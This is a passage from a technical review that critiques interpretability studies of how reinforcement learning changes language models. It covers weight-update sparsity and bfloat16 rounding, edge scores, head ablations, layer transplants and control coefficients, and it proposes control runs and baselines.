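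Rounding could explain much of this pattern. These models store weights in bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that moves by less than 0.00006 rounds back to its starting value. The usual optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At the rate Shi and colleagues used for GRPO, 0.000001, a weight that moved up or down at random for 1,000 steps would typically end up about 0.00003 from where it started, too little to change its saved value. At their rate for SFT, it would end up 0.0016 away. A difference in learning rate alone could therefore make one method's updates look sparse and another's look dense.

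Several other findings are also what rounding would produce:

- Normalisation weights hardly changed. These usually start pretraining at 1, and near 1 the stored values are at least 0.0039 apart.
- Two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights. About 60 per cent of those changed in one run had also changed in the other, against 37 per cent expected by chance. But small weights register small movements more easily (near 0.005, a movement of 0.000015 is enough), so the same small weights would tend to show up in every run. A fairer baseline would draw random weights of similar size.
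- The updates had almost full rank, about 99 per cent of the maximum. Rounding scatters small errors across a matrix, and this alone can make it full rank. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and 999 of 0.01 also has full rank, though almost all of it lies in one direction.

Rounding may not be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 8,000 steps, and 86 per cent of its weights were still unchanged. At the same learning rate, random movement over that many steps would typically reach 0.00009, enough to change the stored value of a weight near 0.02. Many training programs keep more precise copies of the weights, and comparing those would show how many really stayed the same. The count of unchanged weights in the saved model is correct whether or not rounding explains it.

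Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. For PRIME, an online method, the new model matched the original on 90.5 per cent of weights and solved slightly more problems. Most of the match is automatic, because the frozen weights hadn't changed in the first run either. If 77 per cent of weights were frozen, the share unchanged in the released PRIME model, only about 59 per cent of the rest matched. The new model's accuracy is better evidence that training did not need to update the frozen weights.

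### How small changes fit with higher edge scores

Edge scores can rise broadly after online RL even when few new features appear and weight updates are small, partly because these measures differ greatly in sensitivity. The median rise in activation intensity was about 11 per cent. If every feature became 11 per cent stronger in the trained model, each would have a relative norm of 1.11/2.11, or 0.53. A crosscoder would then class them all as shared and find no new ones, even if edge scores had risen everywhere.

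Small weight changes can produce such a rise if they occur throughout the model and point in directions that are common in its inputs. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all matrices change, which is consistent with this explanation. Changes to query and key matrices could also alter edge scores without creating new features, because attention heads would pass on existing information from different positions.

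Larger gradients may also have contributed to the higher scores, but they can't be the only cause. A change near the output, where Fixed-SAE Track found the most drift, affects the gradients at all earlier layers and could raise scores across the whole model. Kurtosis fell, though, and multiplying all scores by the same factor would have left it unchanged.

The dictionaries could also have missed something, because each covers a single layer and leaves part of the activations unexplained. Both Shi and colleagues and Fixed-SAE Track measured drift or relative norms on text other than the trained model's full answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues computed edge scores at every block, on each model's own answers.

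The evidence best supports the view that online RL mostly changes when and how strongly a model uses features it already has, through small changes in many layers. The interventions on formatting and arithmetic features also support this view. The support is indirect, however, because these studies measured features and edge scores in different models. Weight counts can be compared with edge scores a little more directly, since two of the models in the table above appear to be ones that Zhang and colleagues studied. DeepSeek-Math had more changed weights than Mistral (31.5 against 19.2 per cent), but its intensity rose less consistently. DPO also left most weights unchanged but didn't raise intensity. The share of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to changes in edge scores.

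A direct test would split each edge score by feature. If a dictionary trained on both models' block outputs writes an output as O = c + Σ fⱼdⱼ + ε, where ε is the part it fails to reconstruct, then

$$I_{\text{EAP}}(O,H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L}, c\rangle - \sum_j f_j \langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L}, d_j\rangle - \langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L}, \varepsilon\rangle$$

When both models process the same text, a rise in the strengths fⱼ would mean that the trained model uses existing features more. If the strengths stayed the same but their products with the gradient grew, training would have changed how later layers respond to the features. If the rise were mainly in the last term, the dictionary would have failed to capture what training changed.

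## Testing whether a changed number reflects a learned mechanism

Suppose a researcher trains a model with GRPO and finds that activation intensity has risen by 12 per cent. The table lists four conclusions a reader could draw from this, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The number changed | Intervals over questions and over repeated training runs | Repeating the training gives no rise |
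| Reinforcement learning changed it | Control runs without a useful reward | Training on meaningless rewards raises it just as much |
| Particular components account for the change | The same edges or heads change on new questions and in new runs | Each run gives a different list |
| The better answers depend on those components | Removing or transplanting them changes accuracy | The trained model keeps its gain without them |

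Most published measurements of intensity, entropy and kurtosis show only that the number changed, and often for a single training run.

### Repeating the training as well as the questions

Resampling the questions cannot show whether a second training run would give the same result, because every resample uses the same trained model.

Suppose five GRPO runs that differ only in their random seed raise intensity by 4, 9, 11, 15 and 21 per cent. The average is 12 per cent and the standard error is 2.9, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 20. With only the runs that gave 11 and 15 per cent, the average would be 13, but the interval would run from −12 to 38. It would be that wide because two runs may agree closely by luck, so they give very little information about how much other runs would vary.

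### Control runs

Any further training changes a model's weights, and many internal metrics change with them. To attribute a change to reinforcement learning, one needs control runs that start from the same checkpoint but omit the part of the method thought to cause the change.

One such control is supervised training on matched data. The closest match uses correct answers that the starting model wrote, with the same questions, learning rate and number of updates. If intensity rises as much as it does under GRPO, the rise probably comes from further training on mathematics rather than from GRPO specifically. Shi and colleagues' comparison did not match the learning rate.

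Another control keeps the reinforcement learning but makes the reward uninformative, for example by shuffling the real rewards among the answers to each question. If one of four answers is correct, the high reward then goes to one of the four at random. The updates are about as large as before, but they no longer favour correct answers. If the real reward raises intensity by 12 per cent and the shuffled one raises it by 9, only about 3 points depend on the information in the reward. Accuracy is worth measuring in the control run too, since some of the improvement may also occur without that information.

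Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues ran these controls, so their results cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of further training. Five seeds each for GRPO, shuffled rewards and SFT would take 15 training runs, which is realistic for a model with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

### Finding the same edges and heads again

To test whether particular edges account for a change, a researcher can list the 50 edges whose scores rose most in one training run and count how many are also in the top 50 from another run. With 1,653 edges, two random lists of 50 would share only 1.5 on average. Strong edges have more room to change, so a fairer comparison uses random edges whose starting scores are similar to those of the listed edges.

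In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) tracked individual attention heads through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems and used EAP-IG to find a circuit every 100 steps. They call a head emergent if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. Under SFT, emergent heads accumulated, and about half of them had appeared by step 100. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads to the circuit and keeps those that help the model earn reward.

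This is plausible, but the circuits contain only the highest-scoring edges, so a head near the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change. EAP-IG's circuits also vary with the choice of examples, so some heads would appear in one circuit and not another even if the weights stayed the same. Building two circuits from the same checkpoint, using different problems, would show how many heads differ for this reason.

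Park and colleagues also tested whether the heads matter by setting the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero. They used two models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had not gone through GRPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
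| Emergent reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Without its reasoning heads, the smaller model solved one fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and the larger model solved four more. In the larger model, removing any of the three groups of heads improved the AIME score, so the improvement was not specific to reasoning heads. In the smaller model, removing the trivia heads reduced both scores to zero, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one skill. Removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers would show how much damage to expect from any ablation.

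Park and colleagues took the heads that emerged under GRPO and changed their strength in the model as it was before training. Multiplying the outputs of one group by 1.3 raised accuracy on MATH from 56 to 60 per cent, but halving them raised it to 63. Since accuracy improved either way, the result is weak evidence that stronger heads produced GRPO's gain. Halving the outputs also cut the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent, a loss of three problems. Neither intervention shows whether the trained model needs these heads, because the heads were never removed from it.

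### The temperature experiment

Zhang and colleagues asked whether the internal changes cause the gain in accuracy or only accompany it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers per question, each at most 200 tokens long. A correct answer earned 3 points, a completely wrong one lost half a point, and a near miss earned partial credit. One run used a sampling temperature of 0.6 and the other used 1.0.

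On their account, reinforcement learning works because sampled answers activate pathways that SFT left inactive, and the rewards then strengthen the useful ones. If the temperature is too high, the samples are noisy and the model cannot easily learn which patterns lead to correct answers. The pathways should then develop less, and accuracy should be lower.

The results matched this prediction. At 1.0, rewards varied more within each group of answers than at 0.6. Between steps 40 and 120, activation intensity and entropy also peaked lower at 1.0, and kurtosis fell less. Accuracy levelled off at about 36.5 per cent at 1.0 but reached 51.2 per cent at 0.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that intense and diverse activation is "a key mechanism bridging effective sampling and performance improvement" rather than a by-product.

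The experiment improves on comparing released models because the researchers set the temperature themselves. They did only one run at each temperature, but a gap of almost 15 points in accuracy is probably too large to be due to chance. The smaller gaps between the metric curves could be.

The causal conclusion doesn't follow, however. Temperature affects what the model writes and which answers earn a reward, and therefore every later update. It could affect accuracy and edge scores separately. A by-product of learning would also be smaller in a run that learned less. Setting the learning rate to zero would prevent the gain in accuracy and every internal change, so by the same reasoning each of those changes would count as a cause of the gain.

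Temperature could also affect edge scores through the model's confidence. During sampling, the model divides its logits by the temperature, but the loss used to compute the edge scores takes the undivided logits. Suppose both runs teach the model to choose the correct one of two tokens 99 per cent of the time. This requires a gap of 4.6 between the two logits at a temperature of 1.0, but only 2.8 at 0.6.

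When the researcher computes the loss, the model trained at temperature 0.6 gives the right token a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.99, so the gradient at that token's logit is 0.06 instead of 0.01. The two models sampled equally well during training, but the one trained at 0.6 would probably have higher edge scores. Zhang and colleagues found that intensity changed in the same direction, and comparing each model's average 1 − p would show whether confidence explains it.

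The experiment is also a weak test of their general explanation, that a wider range of sampled answers engages more pathways. A temperature of 1.0 widens the range further, yet the metrics changed less. Calling the additional variety noise is reasonable, but if the metrics had changed more, they could have credited the wider range. A stricter test would define useful variety before training, for instance as the number of different correct solutions per question.

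Part of what the model learned may also have been to finish within the 200-token limit, since an answer cut off before its result cannot be correct. If sampling at temperature 1.0 produced more rambling answers, the model would have had more difficulty learning this in that run.

### Changing the proposed mechanism directly

A direct test would leave the temperature at 0.6 and change the edges. It would use half of the questions to find the edges whose scores rose most, weaken those edges in the trained model, and measure accuracy on the other half. Weakening random edges with similar scores would show how much accuracy the model loses from any disturbance of that size.

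The same idea works during training, where a penalty could hold activation intensity at its starting value while everything else stays the same, much as Miao and colleagues penalised energy loss. If accuracy still reached about 51 per cent, the rise in intensity would be unnecessary for that result. If accuracy stalled, the penalty might have slowed all learning, so the researcher would also need a run with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated quantity.

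Replacing a component's activations with those of the other model is usually gentler than setting them to zero. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes this method, cross-model activation patching, for a base model and a specialised version of it that read the same input. Let A be accuracy, R the trained model and S the reference model. Write R←S for the trained model with a component's activations from the reference model, and S←R for the reverse. Then

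$$\text{share lost} = \frac{A(R) - A(R \leftarrow S)}{A(R) - A(S)}, \qquad \text{share conferred} = \frac{A(S \leftarrow R) - A(S)}{A(R) - A(S)}$$

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applies this design both ways to an 8-billion-parameter model whose accuracy had risen from 0.189 to 0.411 with reinforcement learning, a gain of 0.222. At each step while the model writes its answer, the experiment exchanges only the part of the activations that lies along eight directions per layer. These directions were chosen to separate the model's activations in thinking mode from those in non-thinking mode. If giving the trained model the original model's activations along these directions lowered its accuracy to 0.300, for example, half of the gain would be lost. Exchanging eight other directions with similar variance would provide a baseline.

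The share of the gain lost by removing a component can differ greatly from the share gained by transplanting it. If the gain requires both of two components, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, but transplanting only one transfers none of it. If either component is enough by itself, removing one leaves the gain intact, and transplanting one transfers all of it. If reinforcement learning makes pathways redundant, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, removing two pathways together should reduce performance by much more than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone, and this difference should be larger in the trained model than in the reference model.

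Cross-model patching finds where a difference takes effect, which may not be where training changed the weights. Suppose training changes only layer 5, so that it marks a number as important, and an unchanged head in layer 20 copies marked numbers into the answer. Patching layer 20's output would transfer the gain even though its weights are the same in both models. *Weight Patching* draws this distinction and moves parameters between the models to find the source of a change.

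### Transplanted and frozen layers

Copying whole layers is the simplest way to move parameters. *Beyond Learning* (2026) transplants modules between related language models without further training and measures "recovery", the share of the accuracy gap that the transplant closes. Its best results use whichever number of modules gave the highest accuracy. Anyone who selects modules this way should measure recovery on new questions, because the best of many attempts will look good partly by chance.

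Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, transplanted layers in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They studied three public training recipes and divided each model into early, middle and late thirds. They copied different combinations of thirds from the model after reinforcement learning into the model from before that training. One test measured reasoning on text alone. Another, which they call vision-to-reasoning alignment, counted the questions a model could answer both from the image and from a written description of it.

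Copying the middle and late thirds of the layers together improved both scores in all three recipes, by 1 to 5 points. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers carry a transferable improvement. But three of the other five combinations each improved five of the six scores, so this combination is less distinctive than it first appears.

Some individual results are also hard to explain as a transfer of skill. In one recipe, copying only the early third raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, although the model scored only 62 after full reinforcement learning. In another, reinforcement learning left the reasoning score at 78, so there was no gain to transfer.

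They also repeated the reinforcement learning for one recipe with one third of the layers frozen each time.

| Model | Vision-to-reasoning alignment (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21 | 26 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers frozen | 27 | 34 |

Li and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the gains require changes to the middle and late layers. With the late layers frozen, the model kept the whole gain in reasoning and three-quarters of the gain in alignment. With the middle layers frozen, it did at least as well as the ordinary model on both tests. All the scores are whole percentages, so each test may have had only 100 questions. In that case, a score of 34 would have a standard error of almost 5 points, and most differences in the table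 could be due to chance.

Unlike ablation, freezing tests whether training can reach the gain without changing certain layers. A model trained with those layers frozen may learn another way to solve the problems, so even if freezing reduces the gain only slightly, the ordinary trained model may still use its changes to those layers.

A finer version of this test blocks training from changing particular features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used it for supervised fine-tuning. Blocking features shared by the base and fine-tuned models eliminated the reasoning ability, while blocking features found only in the base model preserved it. Shared features usually far outnumber base-only ones, so blocking equal numbers of each would make the comparison fairer.

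### Measuring control with a gate on each block

Patching every component in turn is slow. Tan and colleagues propose a faster measure, based on a method from biology for finding which steps of a metabolic process limit its overall rate. They attach an adjustable gate to each attention and feed-forward block, 56 in Qwen2.5-7B:

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + \sum_{k \text{ in layer } \ell} g_k f_k(h^{\ell})$$

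Here f_k is the output of block k. A gate of 1 leaves the model as it was, and a gate of 0 removes the block. Let ℓ_m be the average log-likelihood of correct answers to questions from task family m (mathematics, programming or logic). The control coefficient is

$$C_{m,k} = \frac{1}{\ell_m} \frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial g_k}\Big|_{g=1}$$

For example, suppose the log-likelihood is −20 and opening a gate by 1 per cent raises it to −19.9. The derivative is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and dividing by the log-likelihood gives a coefficient of −0.5. Because log-likelihoods are negative, a component that helps the model has a negative coefficient. One backward pass per family gives the coefficients of all 56 blocks.

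A component with a large output may have no control over the model's answer. For example, suppose two components write to a final state with two coordinates. Component 1 writes (10, 0) and component 2 writes (0, 1). The model chooses the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−y), where y is the second coordinate.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of output | 10 | 1 |
| Probability of the right answer with both components | 0.73 | 0.73 |
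| Probability after removing this component | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Control coefficient | 0 | −0.86 |

Component 1 has ten times the output of component 2 but no effect on the answer in this simple model, which leaves out normalisation. If the model normalised the vector before the output, removing component 1 would make the second coordinate about ten times larger relative to the whole vector, and the answer would change. Tan and colleagues' general proof accounts for this by choosing an output at right angles to the gradient of the log-likelihood, which already includes the final normalisation.

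The example is a good argument against judging a component by the length of its output, but a much weaker one against activation intensity, because an edge score already includes the gradient. In the example, the edge from component 1 to the output layer scores zero.

In fact, edge scores and control coefficients are closely related. Opening a block's gate strengthens all of its outgoing edges at once, so for a single answer with average loss 𝓛,

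$$C_k = -\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}} \sum_H I_{\text{EAP}}(O_k, H)$$

where the sum covers every later block that reads the output O_k, and the output layer. Activation intensity takes the absolute value of each edge score before averaging, whereas the control coefficient lets positive and negative scores cancel. If a block has two outgoing edges that score 0.3 and −0.3, its average absolute score is 0.3, but its control coefficient is zero. The other differences are that the control coefficient divides by the loss and uses a fixed correct answer instead of the model's own.

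The coefficient measures how sensitive the current model's log-likelihood is to the gates, regardless of what the model learned during reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues describe it as control over the gain from training, which they define as the trained model's log-likelihood minus the reference model's. But the gates do not affect the reference model, so its term disappears from the derivative. The untrained model also has coefficients, although its gain is zero. A block that was equally important before and after training can have a large coefficient without having contributed to the improvement. Finding out what training changed requires comparing the two models' coefficients or moving components between the models.

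### How much control the tasks share

Tan and colleagues arrange the coefficients in a matrix C with one row for each task family and one column for each block. They then ask how far the families depend on the same pattern of blocks:

$$B = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(CC^{\top})}{\operatorname{tr}(CC^{\top})}$$

The denominator is the sum of all squared coefficients, called the energy of the matrix. The numerator is the most energy that lies along any one direction. With two tasks and two blocks, rows of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 50 per cent, the lowest possible value, because each task depends on its own block. Rows of (1, 0) and (2, 0) give 100 per cent. But rows of (3, 0) and (0, 1) give 90 per cent, even though the tasks have no block in common, because one row is much longer. A high value can therefore mean either shared control or one task with unusually large coefficients.

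Their training method, CD-RFT, adds this share to the GRPO loss as a penalty. After each training step, it also makes up to 12 extra updates, stopping early if the estimated share falls to 70 per cent. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Coverage is the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 to 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| Model | Shared control (%) | Coverage (%) |
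|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.4 ± 3.8 | 84.7 |
| GRPO | 81.1 ± 4.2 | 86.4 |
| CD-RFT | 68.9 ± 3.8 | 87.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 79.5 ± 5.0 | 85.1 |
| CD-RFT with KL penalty | 73.4 ± 5.0 | 87.6 |

The evidence that ordinary GRPO reduces shared control is weak, although Tan and colleagues take these results to mean that reinforcement learning reduces it and that their penalty reduces it further. The base model and GRPO differ by only 2.3 points, which is less than either standard error. In Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding fall was 3.4 ± 2.4 points, which is also compatible with no change.

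The further reduction under CD-RFT is better supported, though its size is uncertain. Each estimate uses only three correct answers per task family, and Tan and colleagues repeated it with seven different draws. They report that, on the same draws, CD-RFT differs from GRPO by −15.5 ± 6.5 points in one part of the paper and −12.3 ± 3.1 in another. With seven draws, the 95 per cent interval just includes zero for the first figure and clearly excludes it for the second.

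The measure is more convincing when every row is scaled to the same length. This version fell by 7.6 ± 2.1 points, and on all seven draws, so the penalty did make the tasks depend on more distinct patterns of blocks. The absolute cosine similarity between the programming and logic rows fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

The seven draws vary only the questions, and each version of the model still comes from just one training run. The coefficient is also a first-order estimate, with the same weaknesses as gradient attribution in general.

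### Does lowering shared control improve the model?

CD-RFT training targeted a share of 70 per cent and produced 68.9, so the model's lower share is not evidence that the share matters. That evidence has to come from something the penalty did not optimise directly, such as accuracy. CD-RFT's lead over GRPO in single-attempt accuracy narrowed from 1.3 points after 1,000 steps to 0.6 points after 1,500.

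Tan and colleagues lowered the target further, to 55 per cent, which might have been expected to help if less sharing made a model better. Instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 57.7 to 54.7 per cent, below GRPO's 57.5. They interpret this as over-compression, meaning that some reduction in sharing helps but too much does harm. That may be true, but the figures fit equally well with a penalty that gives no benefit at moderate strength and does harm when strong.

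Coverage does not increase in proportion to the reduction in sharing either. Without the KL penalty, CD-RFT lowered the share by about 12 points relative to GRPO, and coverage rose by 1.1 points. With the penalty, the share fell by only 6 points, but coverage rose by 2.5. That second run applied the extra updates on only 16 of its 1,500 steps, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain much of the improvement.

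In the run without the KL penalty, CD-RFT made extra updates at every step, using correct answers to a small set of questions. These updates might affect accuracy regardless of their effect on shared control, and no control run tested this. Such a run could make the same number of extra updates with the penalty's weights shuffled among the blocks. If accuracy improved just as much, lower shared control would not be the reason.

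### Comparisons in which there is nothing to find

Most internal measures have no natural zero, so a researcher needs to know what value they would take on meaningless input. Tan and colleagues estimated this value for shared control. The lowest possible share for three task families is 33.3 per cent, but 50,000 simulated 3-by-56 matrices of random numbers had an average share of 42.8 per cent, and 99 per cent of them were below 51.9 per cent. Five untrained base models had shares between 59.2 and 83.4 per cent, so their control was more concentrated than chance would produce.

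Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat, though. If a transformer's first and last blocks strongly affect its predictions on any text, all three rows will have large values in the same places, and the share will be high whether or not the tasks share a skill. Computing the coefficients on ordinary prose as a fourth task would help to distinguish a shared skill from this general effect.

Running the whole analysis on a transformer with random weights would test whether the method reports structure that training did not produce. EAP-IG ranks the edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it will return a circuit of the requested size even for a network that has learned nothing. A sparse autoencoder will likewise find a dictionary of directions for random activations. If the random network's circuit or dictionary looks much the same as the trained model's, finding one in the trained model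 is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

Comparisons before and after reinforcement learning can use a more specific baseline, made by subtracting the reference model's weights from the trained model's, shuffling the differences within each matrix, and adding them back to the reference model. The shuffled model has changed by the same amount and in the same number of weights as the trained model, but the changes no longer contain anything learned in training. If its activation intensity also rises by 12 per cent, the metric is responding to any disturbance of that size.

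Learned changes tend to line up with a model's usual inputs, so shuffled changes of the same size may hardly affect its output. A second version of the shuffled model can enlarge the changes until its output probabilities are as far from the reference model's as the trained model's are. The shuffled model may no longer solve the questions, so it is best to score all the models on the same fixed answers.

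Patching experiments need their own baselines. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched attention heads on 32 mathematical word problems to push a model towards its behaviour when reasoning step by step. It also patched the same kinds of heads with activations from a different question, and with random activations. Activations from a different question still had some effect, which the paper interprets as a sign that some of the information in the heads is reusable. This inference is sound only if random activations do clearly worse. With 32 problems, each problem changes a score by about 3 percentage points.
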